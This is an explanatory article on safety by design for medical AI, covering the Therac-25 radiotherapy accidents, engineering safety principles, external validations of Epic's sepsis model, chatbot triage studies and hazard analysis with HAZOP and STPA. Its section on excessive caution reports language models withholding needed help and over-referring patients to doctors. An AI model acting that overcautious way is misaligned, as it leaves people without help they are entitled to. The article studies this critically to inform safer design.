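# Safety by Design for AI in Medicine and Other High-Stakes Fields

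## What safety by design means

Safety by design means finding the ways a system could harm people while engineers are still designing it, and removing or containing those hazards before anyone uses it. Warnings, training and repairs after release are still needed, but the design has to provide most of the protection. Builders of bridges, boilers, chemical plants and aircraft worked out the principles. Developers of medical artificial intelligence (AI) now have to apply them to products that learn their behaviour from data and that read scans, suggest treatments or guide surgical instruments. One of the most widely cited lessons comes from a 1980s radiotherapy machine that contained no AI.

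### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that treated tumours with a beam of electrons or, for deeper tissue, with X-rays made from that beam. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company, made it. Eleven machines went into service, five in the United States and six in Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

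An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to block it when a part was out of position. Its computer only added convenience to hardware that could run without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware protections, relying on software for much of the protection instead.

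On 21 March 1986 an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray where the prescription called for electrons. She noticed the mistake and corrected it quickly, because she had done so many times. One part of the program had already chosen the beam settings for X-rays, but another part moved the turntable, which places equipment in the beam's path, to the position for electrons. The software did not check whether the two matched. When the screen showed "beam ready", she started the treatment, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which no manual at the hospital explained. The display reported that 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested had been delivered, so she pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause.

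The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The radiation saturated the chambers that measured the dose, which made them read low. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who died on 1 May.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Students trained on one at the University of Chicago, and whenever a new class began, fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week. Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced the failures to unusual ways of editing the treatment settings. Leveson and Turner explain that the error was only a nuisance on that machine because the independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

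*Harm* is injury or damage to health, and in medicine it includes harm from a late or missed diagnosis or treatment. A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. In these events, it was a high-current beam with the turntable in the wrong position. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Epistemic uncertainty* means not knowing the probabilities themselves. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) illustrates the difference with a gambler at a roulette table, who faces risk, and someone choosing between two dinner parties, who faces uncertainty. Most engineering decisions are closer to the second case.

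AECL mistook one for the other. In March 1983 it drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it and attaches a probability to each. AECL left out software errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them. Yet the tree gave a probability of 10<sup>-11</sup> for the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup> for it selecting the wrong mode, and the report justified neither number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a microswitch, modified the machines and told customers that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. That December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns. The clinic's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the accelerator could be at fault, given the improvement AECL had claimed.

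Researchers disagree about how far to distrust such numbers. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, rejects probability estimates for software failures altogether and wants engineers to design for the worst case. In every software accident she had investigated or read about in thirty years, a risk assessment had persuaded somebody that the accident could not happen. She contrasts this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and therefore excludes forecasts. The programme had lost no submarine in 54 years, whereas the Navy had previously lost one every three years on average. That record is striking, but a single programme cannot show how much leaving out probabilities contributed to it. Hansson takes the milder view that calculated probabilities are useful in design but should not settle decisions on their own. His view fits medicine better, if only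 because ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to estimate and evaluate risks (*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, 2026).

### Four strategies

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves (called safety margins here), safe failure and procedural safeguards. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) applied these four groups to machine learning systems. They define safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes severe enough to count as harm.

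Inherently safe design takes the hazard out of the system. An airship without hydrogen needs no equipment to stop hydrogen from igniting. The Therac-6, the first of the Therac radiotherapy machines, produced only X-rays, so no operator could leave it set half for X-rays and half for electrons. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes an order of precedence in which safety engineers are supposed to try this approach first. Removing a hazard can also limit what a system does. The Therac-6, for example, could not treat shallow tumours with electrons.

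A safety margin is capacity or caution beyond what the expected conditions require. A bridge built with a safety factor of 2 should bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. The factor partly covers ordinary variation in loads and materials, which statistics can describe at least roughly. Hansson points out that it also covers imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error, and no calculation can correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Varshney and Alemzadeh's medical example is planning robotic surgery, where an optimisation method can look for a plan that keeps uncertainty about the task low while leaving the instruments as dexterous as possible.

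Safe failure means designing a system so that when it stops working, as it sometimes will, it stops harmlessly. The dead man's handle halts a train when the driver falls asleep, and the Therac-20's circuits stopped the beam when its settings were wrong. In medicine, stopping is not always harmless. A patient whose surgical robot fails mid-operation still needs the operation, so the surgical team must be able to restart the machine, finish by conventional means or, if the patient's condition allows, postpone. A failure should be judged by whether it leaves the patient less protected than they would be without the system.

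Procedural safeguards, such as training, audits, posted warnings and review, lie outside the core function. After the Tyler deaths, AECL issued interim operating instructions for the Therac-25. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the machine still posed a significant risk of serious injury even when clinics followed them, and it asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. Procedures also lapse without anyone noticing. The Tyler operator was supposed to watch and listen to her patient from outside the shielded room, but on the day of the first accident the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

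Hansson argues for keeping backup safeguards even when a strong first defence tempts designers to save on them. His example is the *Titanic*, whose hull had sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Because people believed the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, and the same money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson would still keep the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. This argument is persuasive for lifeboats, but it gives no rule for when to stop adding barriers, since any calculation may be wrong and a hospital could spend the money for one more safeguard on other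 patients.

Other branches of engineering have settled the balance differently. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* (van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues, 2021), from Delft University of Technology, compares eight of them. Chemical engineers follow principles that Trevor Kletz set out in the 1980s, such as keeping less of a dangerous substance on site or cleaning with water and detergent instead of a flammable solvent. Aircraft designers install two, three or four of each critical part of the flight controls, and they shape the airframe so that it glides stably with no input from pilot or engine. Structural engineers multiply loads by standard factors, but these calculations omit errors by designers and users, which cause about 90% of failures.

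The methods are hard to transfer between fields. Aviation has a handful of large manufacturers under strict supervision, while construction has many small contractors competing on price, so a safety culture that works in aviation would be hard to maintain in construction. Young technologies also face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easier to change early in development, when people know little about its dangers, and harder to change by the time they know them. Van Gelder and colleagues therefore want designers to plan how to detect unexpected harms early as well as how to prevent expected ones.

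### Why a low average error is not safety

The engineers of the Therac-25 could read its program, but a modern medical AI model has no hand-written rules to read. Instead, a training program adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, until the model's answers on a set of examples are close to the correct ones.

Suppose there are *m* examples. Each consists of an input *x<sub>i</sub>*, say a chest X-ray, and the correct answer *y<sub>i</sub>*. The model is a function *h* that turns the image into an answer, and a loss function *L* gives a number for how far that answer is from the correct one. Training looks for the *h* that makes the average loss small:

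$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

Statisticians call this average the *empirical risk*, and the method empirical risk minimisation. Here "risk" means average error, not the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The method relies on the fact that, as the number of examples grows, the average over them approaches the average over the whole population they came from. Varshney and Alemzadeh grant that minimising empirical risk also lowers the probability of harm, but they give three reasons why this is not enough.

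The usual loss function measures how far a model's answer is from the correct one, regardless of the consequences for the patient. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, ten have cancer. One model labels everybody healthy and is wrong ten times, an average error of 1%. Another detects all ten cancers but raises 20 false alarms, an average error of 2%. If every mistake counts the same, training favours the model that misses every cancer. If a missed cancer counts a hundred times as much as a false alarm, the average loss is 1.0 for the first model and 0.02 for the second. Developers can build such weights into the loss function, which partly fixes the problem. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a surgical robot has too many possible outcomes to list, let alone weight. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest learning from past accidents, and they analysed 14 years of adverse-event reports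 to the FDA to find out which failures of surgical robots had been severe.

The average is also reliable only if future cases resemble the training data. The examples may come from a different population, and the developer may have no way to find out. Or they may come from the right population but include very few patients with certain rare combinations of age, anatomy and illness. The model still produces an output for those patients, based only on its *inductive bias*, the kind of pattern its mathematical form favours. With surgical robots, the training data often show selected exercises by well-trained surgeons, which may not represent what happens in a real operation. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of US researchers, warns that each new patient might fall outside the training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025)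 says that existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data cover a new input well, and that for images it is unclear what "cover" should mean, since every image lies far from every other.

Finally, a model's average error rate describes many cases and may not match the rate in a small clinic. If a clinic uses a model with a true error rate of 2% on only 20 patients, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%, and a single error makes the clinic's own rate 5%. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gives more weight to a model's largest error than to its average error when the model will be used on only a few patients.

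This last point has weakened somewhat. Varshney divided applications into consequential ones with few predictions, such as diagnosis, and trivial ones with millions, such as choosing the top news story for a web page. A screening model that reads images for a whole country makes consequential predictions in very large numbers, so its operators can measure its average error accurately. They may still overlook a small group of patients on whom it regularly fails, because those errors barely change the average.

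The National Academies' committee considers it essentially impossible for statistical learning alone to reach the reliability expected of safety-critical software. The committee counts an error rate of 5% as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while software safety standards expect critical subsystems to fail at rates below 10<sup>-9</sup>. The comparison is a little unfair, since a wrong label is not necessarily a dangerous failure. But if the committee is right, much of the safety has to come from the system around the model.

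### Reliability, security, accuracy and testing

People often use "safe" for several other virtues, and a product can have any of them and still injure patients.

A system is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. The Chicago Therac-20 was safe but unreliable, since it shut down several times a week. Software more often has the opposite problem of being reliable but unsafe, like a diagnostic model that gives the same wrong answer for the same image every time. Leveson holds that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program does what was asked but the request was wrong. The Therac-25 was unusual in that coding errors contributed to its accidents.

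Safety deals with accidents, and security with deliberate attacks. They overlap in the harm they prevent, because a wrong dose hurts a patient just as much whether a bug or an intruder caused it. But designing for security means anticipating someone who is looking for the system's weakest point. Attacks on learned models can involve very small changes to the input. The National Academies reproduce a picture of a school bus that a network classified as an ostrich after changes a person would not notice.

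Accuracy has been the main design requirement for learning algorithms, but in the invented cancer example above, the more accurate model was also more dangerous. *Science of Safe AI* argues that safety should be a requirement alongside accuracy from the start. It would count even a correct prediction as unsafe if the model reached it for the wrong reasons, since those reasons may not hold for the next patient.

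Safety by design most directly opposes testing a finished product until it seems safe. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the Therac-25 software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, he clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident, but a fault that injured one patient in a thousand would have about a 61% chance of injuring none of 500. The Tyler fault also occurred only when the operator typed quickly at a particular moment. Ed Miller, an FDA official who reviewed the case, thought testing was unlikely to find every error of that sort and concluded that designers must prevent catastrophe when failures occur. Fixing each bug as it appeared did not help much either. In January 1987, a different software defect caused a second patient at Yakima to receive an overdose. The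 final corrections included a hardware circuit that cuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the cause.

Safety by design still includes testing, provided developers use the tests to look for failures. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) calls scores on fixed sets of images dangerously insufficient for medical use. It recommends that developers state rules a model must never break, then actively search for inputs that cause it to break them.

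### The life cycle of a medical AI product

A medical AI product often begins as a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that many different products can build on. Developers adapt it to a task such as describing chest X-rays, usually by training it further on examples. They turn it into a product by adding a user interface, connections to hospital records, limits on what it will answer, and an intended use, which states the purpose, patients, users and setting. During validation, they gather evidence that the product is safe and effective for that use. Deployment brings it into clinics with their own scanners, staff and habits. After each update to the model or the software around it, the manufacturer has to check which earlier safety decisions still hold. At retirement, the clinic withdraws the product and needs a replacement. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025)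 calls for safety work in every phase, starting when developers set the objective and identify the uses in which a mistake, such as a misdiagnosis, could harm someone.

Building many products on one AI model has a precedent in the Therac family. A single programmer developed the Therac-25 software from a program begun in 1972 for the Therac-6, and also reused routines from the Therac-20. Long use did not make those routines safe in the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner write that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, not of the software itself. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until a bug involved in one of the accidents was also found in the Therac-20.

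## Why errors cost more in medicine

Doctors often cannot undo the harm from a wrong or late decision, even if the software that contributed to it is later corrected. In sepsis, for example, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and treatment has to start quickly. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

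US hospitals have used software to predict sepsis for years. Much of it comes from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. Dutta and colleagues think Epic's sepsis model may be the most widely used machine learning model in health care. Several research groups have compared the model's predictions with what happened to patients, and their results illustrate most of the difficulties below.

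### Rare conditions

Most people screened for a disease do not have it. A screening tool's *sensitivity* is the share of sick people it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy people it does not flag. Suppose both are 90% and the tool is used on 10,000 patients.

| | Disease in 1% of patients | Disease in 10% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cases found | 90 | 900 |
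| Cases missed | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 990 | 900 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.3% | 50% |

When the disease is rare, the healthy group is so large that a 10% error rate within it produces eleven times as many false alarms as true ones. The share of alarms that are right, or *positive predictive value* (PPV), depends on the sensitivity *Se*, the specificity *Sp* and the prevalence *p*:

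$$PPV = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

To make half the alarms correct at 1% prevalence without missing more cases, developers would have to raise specificity from 90% to about 99.1%.

When a condition is rare, the absence of an alarm also looks more informative than it is. In the 1% example, 99.9% of the patients without an alarm are healthy, but 99% of all the patients were healthy to begin with. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) compared the first version of Epic's model with a computer-generated random alert in two Houston emergency departments. Of the patients for whom the model raised no alert, 97.7% did not have sepsis, compared with 98% for the random alert.

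*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, during which the second version produced scores that staff did not see. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. The sensitivity was 62% and the specificity 87.6%, which by the formula gives a PPV of about 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one.

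Sensitivity and specificity changed with prevalence in these hospitals, although the textbook calculation assumes they stay the same. Alarms were correct 13.7% of the time for patients over 69 and 22.9% of the time for those under 34, even though the older group's sepsis rate was ten times as high, which should have made its alarms correct far more often. This happened because the model wrongly flagged almost a third of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. It also missed nearly two-thirds of the sepsis cases in the younger group.

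### Outcomes that become known late

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time.

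Epic had reported much better results. Its AUROC figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, and random guessing gives 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician ordered antibiotics or tests. The company had in effect trained the model to predict what clinicians were about to notice anyway. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

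The disagreement is hard to settle because doctors can often be certain about sepsis only in retrospect, and even then they use several definitions. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under one definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third. The AUROC of Epic's second version ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

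Some errors never enter hospital records, so a developer who waits for them to show up there may miss them. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the software and the staff both overlooked someone with sepsis, that patient counted as not having it, so the true sensitivity may be lower than the measured one. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later help confirm the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large distortion of the second kind less likely.

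### Differences between hospitals and patients

The same software can work well in one hospital and poorly in another. Researchers from three universities examined the first version of Epic's sepsis model in nine hospitals, using data from more than 800,000 patient visits. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people, which would make the model weakest in the hospitals whose patients need it most.

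In Houston, where most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor, Ostermayer and colleagues found a sensitivity of 14.7% within six hours of an alert. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic replaced the model in 2022 with one that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems, and it outperformed the first version at every site. Its AUROC was 0.92 at a public hospital group in Cleveland and 0.82 at the University of Michigan's referral centre. When they set the model to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of its alarms were correct. Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 to reach that sensitivity, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to alert at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, the same software would have missed more patients there.

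Medical imaging presents similar difficulties. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* describes models that classify scans well on data similar to their training data but often lose much of their accuracy on data from other sources.

### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Stopping is a safe default for a train, but medicine often has no safe default, because a disease continues even when the software gives no output. Designers therefore have to compare the risk of acting with the risk of not acting.

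Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both risks in *First, do NOHARM*. They built a benchmark, NOHARM, from real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients' identities. It has 100 cases in ten specialties and 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice. Physicians rated how much each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, would help or hurt the patient. Three physicians rated each action, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

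In the latest version of their study, with tests from May and June 2026, Wu and colleagues report on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, in which a system left out something the patient needed. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model tested.

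These are potential harms, since nobody treated a patient based on the answers. The reported share of omissions may also be too high, because an automated grader compared each answer with the list and often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might add without being told, but doctors also leave things out. In a randomised part of the study, 101 US generalist physicians wrote better plans with help from the language model GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. They still omitted many of the appropriate steps it had suggested, and scored below leading models used alone.

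In January 2026 researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, 1,248 prompts based on 39 clinical scenarios (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). One scenario described sudden, tearing chest pain spreading to the back, a sign that the wall of the aorta may be splitting. All 32 answers told the patient to go to the emergency department. A refusal could have led to the death of someone who did not recognise the danger. A fixed message telling everyone with chest pain to seek emergency care would have protected that person just as well. A chatbot can therefore have a fairly safe default for this symptom, although it will send some people to hospital needlessly.

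There is no such simple rule for asthma, because many attacks do not need a hospital. The study's most widely reported finding was that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health did not underrate any of the four other emergencies that were more obvious, including stroke and the aortic case. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect typical use, according to the British medical magazine Pulse.

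*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) supports part of that objection. The researchers gave six other models the standard versions of the asthma and diabetes cases. The models underrated the urgency 17% of the time when they had to choose one of four letters, as in the original test, and 50% of the time when they answered in their own words. Every free-text answer that underrated the urgency recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as too slow. In a separate asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers by letter and in all 25 in free text. Because the results depend so much on the format, neither the 17% nor the 50% is a reliable estimate of how often a chatbot endangers its users.

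A screening tool's failure can do more harm when nobody notices it. If a sepsis alert visibly goes offline, nurses and doctors can watch patients as they did before. But if it runs normally and fails to flag someone, they may take the lack of an alert as reassurance. The second version of Epic's sepsis model produces no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria during that gap. Staff could easily mistake the lack of a score for a low-risk result.

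When a system fails to raise an alert, the patient also loses any benefit the alert would have brought. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a five-hospital study of another sepsis system, TREWS. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. However, the researchers did not assign prompt responses at random, so other differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

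A medical AI system can fall back safely when another form of care is available and the people providing it know they have to take over, so the claim that medicine has no safe default is too broad. Without those arrangements, a system that abstains, meaning that it declines to answer and passes the case on, leaves the patient untreated.

### The cost of excessive caution

Developers who fear harmful advice can make a model so cautious that it withholds help. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six language models separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions, with higher scores being worse. All six did worse on omissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave less harmful advice than Mistral Large (0.09 against 0.61) but had worse omissions (1.13 against 0.86). Anthropic's Claude Opus did better than Mistral Large on both, with 0.16 for harmful advice and 0.79 for omissions, though an Opus model also did the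 scoring, which makes its lead less convincing. If the result holds, a developer can reduce harmful advice without withholding more help.

An overly cautious AI can also recommend too much care. When the right advice was to stay at home, ChatGPT Health told people to see a doctor in 65% of answers. The rate was 95% when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, and 34% when it also included vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results. An unnecessary appointment does much less harm than a missed emergency, but across a service with millions of users, such appointments take up time that other patients need, and some lead to tests and treatments that carry risks.

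False alarms take up hospital staff's attention. At the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts from Epic's second version to catch one case of sepsis arising within 12 hours. People who face mostly false alarms become less likely to respond to the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient for a set period, such as eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this on the Boston data, judging each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because an early false alarm had often silenced a later true one. Hospitals should therefore test a silencing rule as carefully as the model itself.

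### One error in many hospitals

A doctor's mistaken belief mainly affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague may see the case differently, but a model can repeat an error wherever it runs. Of the 33 emergencies that ChatGPT Health underrated in the Mount Sinai test, 28 concerned the same asthma attack, although the researchers had varied the patient's race, sex and circumstances.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model. If a flaw made it miss one extra patient a month at each hospital, it would miss 8,772 more patients a year, yet each hospital would see only an occasional bad outcome and might not suspect the software. Local retraining makes the copies less alike, which could limit the spread of an error, but each hospital then has its own version to check.

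One advantage of shared software is that a single update or recall can correct every copy, but hospitals have to install the correction. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model almost three years after the company released its replacement.

A second opinion helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Wu and colleagues had language models review one another's advice. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams of models from one company, probably because models from different companies made fewer of the same errors. The gains also depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, so adding a weak one for variety could make the advice worse.

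### Aviation and driving

Aircraft and cars can also kill people in rare situations that designers did not foresee, and their makers install the same software in whole fleets. Aviation has shown how safe such machines can become. The National Academies report a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

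Medical care, like a plane in flight, cannot easily stop when something goes wrong. Aircraft designers respond with duplicated controls and trained pilots. A car can usually stop, and the National Academies note that some manufacturers turn off driver assistance when the risk is high. A hospital that copied that rule would withdraw the software from its sickest patients, which would help them only if staff could care for them at least as well without it.

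Investigators also learn about aviation's worst failures quickly, because a crash is obvious and they can examine the wreckage. Doctors may not discover a missed cancer until years later, when nobody can say whether the tumour was visible on the original scan.

Most airline passengers are healthy and would be safe at home, so almost any added danger is the airline's responsibility. Patients are often in danger before the software does anything, so a medical product with an error rate that no airline would accept can still save lives. That is a reason to tolerate some risk, but doing nothing is not the right standard of comparison, because a tool that is better than nothing could still make care worse for a patient who already has a competent doctor.

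## From possible harms to design requirements

Engineers use hazard analysis to turn possible harms into requirements they can build to and test against. They start the analysis before choosing a model and return to it whenever testing or use reveals something new.

### The steps of a hazard analysis

Software for examining prostate biopsies illustrates the steps. Paige, an American company, makes a tool that labels the digital image of a tissue slide as benign or suspicious for cancer. On a suspicious slide, it marks the spot most likely to contain cancer, and it can overlay a map that obscures tissue it rates as harmless. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses the hazards of using the tool in a British National Health Service (NHS) hospital.

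The team first defines the intended use, because the same software can have different hazards depending on when a pathologist looks at it. The FDA approved Paige's detection tool only for checking a diagnosis the pathologist has already made. In Britain and Europe, pathologists may also consult it while making the diagnosis. A pathologist who sees the software's answer before forming an opinion is at greater risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should outweigh it.

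Next, the team lists the hazards. Jia and colleagues map the clinical workflow, from biopsy to slide review, and then look for departures from it that could harm a patient. One obvious hazard is that the software labels a slide containing cancer as benign.

For each hazard, the team works backwards to the causes and forwards to the consequences. If the hazard is a missed tumour, the cause might be a blurred scan or training data with few tumours of that type, and the patient might start treatment months late. Jia and colleagues draw this as a bow-tie diagram, with the hazard at the knot, causes on the left, consequences on the right, and safeguards on the paths between them, which makes a path with no safeguard easy to spot.

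The team then rates each hazard's risk by estimating how likely and how severe the harm is, in words if there are no reliable figures. The team uses these ratings to decide which hazards to tackle first, and rates the risks again after adding safeguards.

A requirement that the software must not miss cancers is useless because no software could meet it. A testable version would require the software to flag at least 98% (an invented figure) of slides containing cancer and to refuse images too blurred to read.

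Finally, the team links each requirement to evidence that the product meets it. The figure in the requirement determines how much evidence is needed. If the software flagged only 98% of cancer slides, its chance of flagging all of *n* test slides would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% at 149 slides. A test on 149 independent, representative slides with no misses would therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the software flags at least 98% of cancer slides. To support the same claim for one rare type of tumour, the team would need 149 slides of that type, which it may not be able to find. Engineers can use the links to see which tests to repeat after a change and, later, to build the safety case, the structured argument that the product is safe enough for its use.

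### Methods for finding hazards

An oversight does the most harm when engineers are listing hazards, because nobody designs a safeguard against a hazard that is not on the list. Engineers have several methods to search for hazards systematically.

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team examines a system part by part. For a diagnostic system, the team would ask how the scanner, the network connection, the model and the screen could each fail, and what each failure would cause.

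In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team describes how each step of a process should go, then uses guide words to imagine departures from that description. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends HAZOP among other techniques, including SHARD, a variant for computer systems. SHARD's guide words are incorrect, early, late, commission and omission. For a scan result, "late" might lead the team to consider a report that arrives after the patient has gone home.

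Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from control actions, the decisions and commands that people and machines use to steer a process. The team asks when each action would be unsafe, even if every part worked as designed. For example, Epic's sepsis model often lacks a reliable score in a patient's first hour. A search for broken parts may find nothing wrong, but if a nurse checks the patient less often as a result, that is an unsafe action.

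HAZOP and STPA overlap. A HAZOP team can apply "omission" to a nurse's checks as easily as to a data transfer, and NHS Digital advises that manufacturers may need more than one technique. The advantage of STPA is that it requires the team to include people in its model of the system before looking for what could go wrong.

### An STPA pass on a diagnostic tool

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that proposes a diagnosis for a clinician to accept or reject. The analysis leaves out faults in the data and the algorithm to focus on how the clinician and the software interact.

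The analysis began with four losses to prevent: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, unreliable diagnoses, and loss of clinicians' trust in the system. It then identified five hazards that could lead to these losses. A clinician may rely too heavily on the software, dismiss its advice out of distrust, or misunderstand its output. The software's explanations may be unclear or inconsistent, and communication between the clinician and the software may break down.

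Next they drew the control structure, a diagram showing who or what makes each decision and what information comes back. It contains five control actions: the software provides a diagnosis, the clinician can request clarification, an explanation module gives reasons for the diagnosis, the clinician verifies the diagnosis, and the clinician makes the final decision. In STPA, analysts ask the same four questions about every action, and the table shows answers for the clinician's verification. The first answer matches one in the study, and the others are illustrative.

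| Question | Example of an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Could leaving out the action be unsafe? | The clinician accepts the diagnosis without reviewing it. |
| Could taking the action be unsafe? | The clinician checks the diagnosis against another patient's scan. |
| Could the timing or order be unsafe? | The clinician checks the diagnosis after treatment has begun. |
| Could stopping too soon or continuing too long be unsafe? | The clinician stops after confirming one abnormality and misses another. |

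Hagiwara and colleagues identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, which describe how those actions could happen. In one scenario, an explanation is technically correct but does not fit the way the clinician thinks about the disease, so the clinician misreads it.

They derived six design guidelines from these results and built a prototype screen. The screen reminds clinicians to verify the diagnosis, lets them ask for more explanation, and shows the model's confidence.

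Some of the resulting requirements are hard to test. One constraint is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system, which only restates the hazard. The corresponding guideline is to encourage appropriate reliance, but it doesn't define how much is appropriate. A design team would have to be more specific, for instance by requiring the screen to hide the software's answer until the clinician has entered an opinion.

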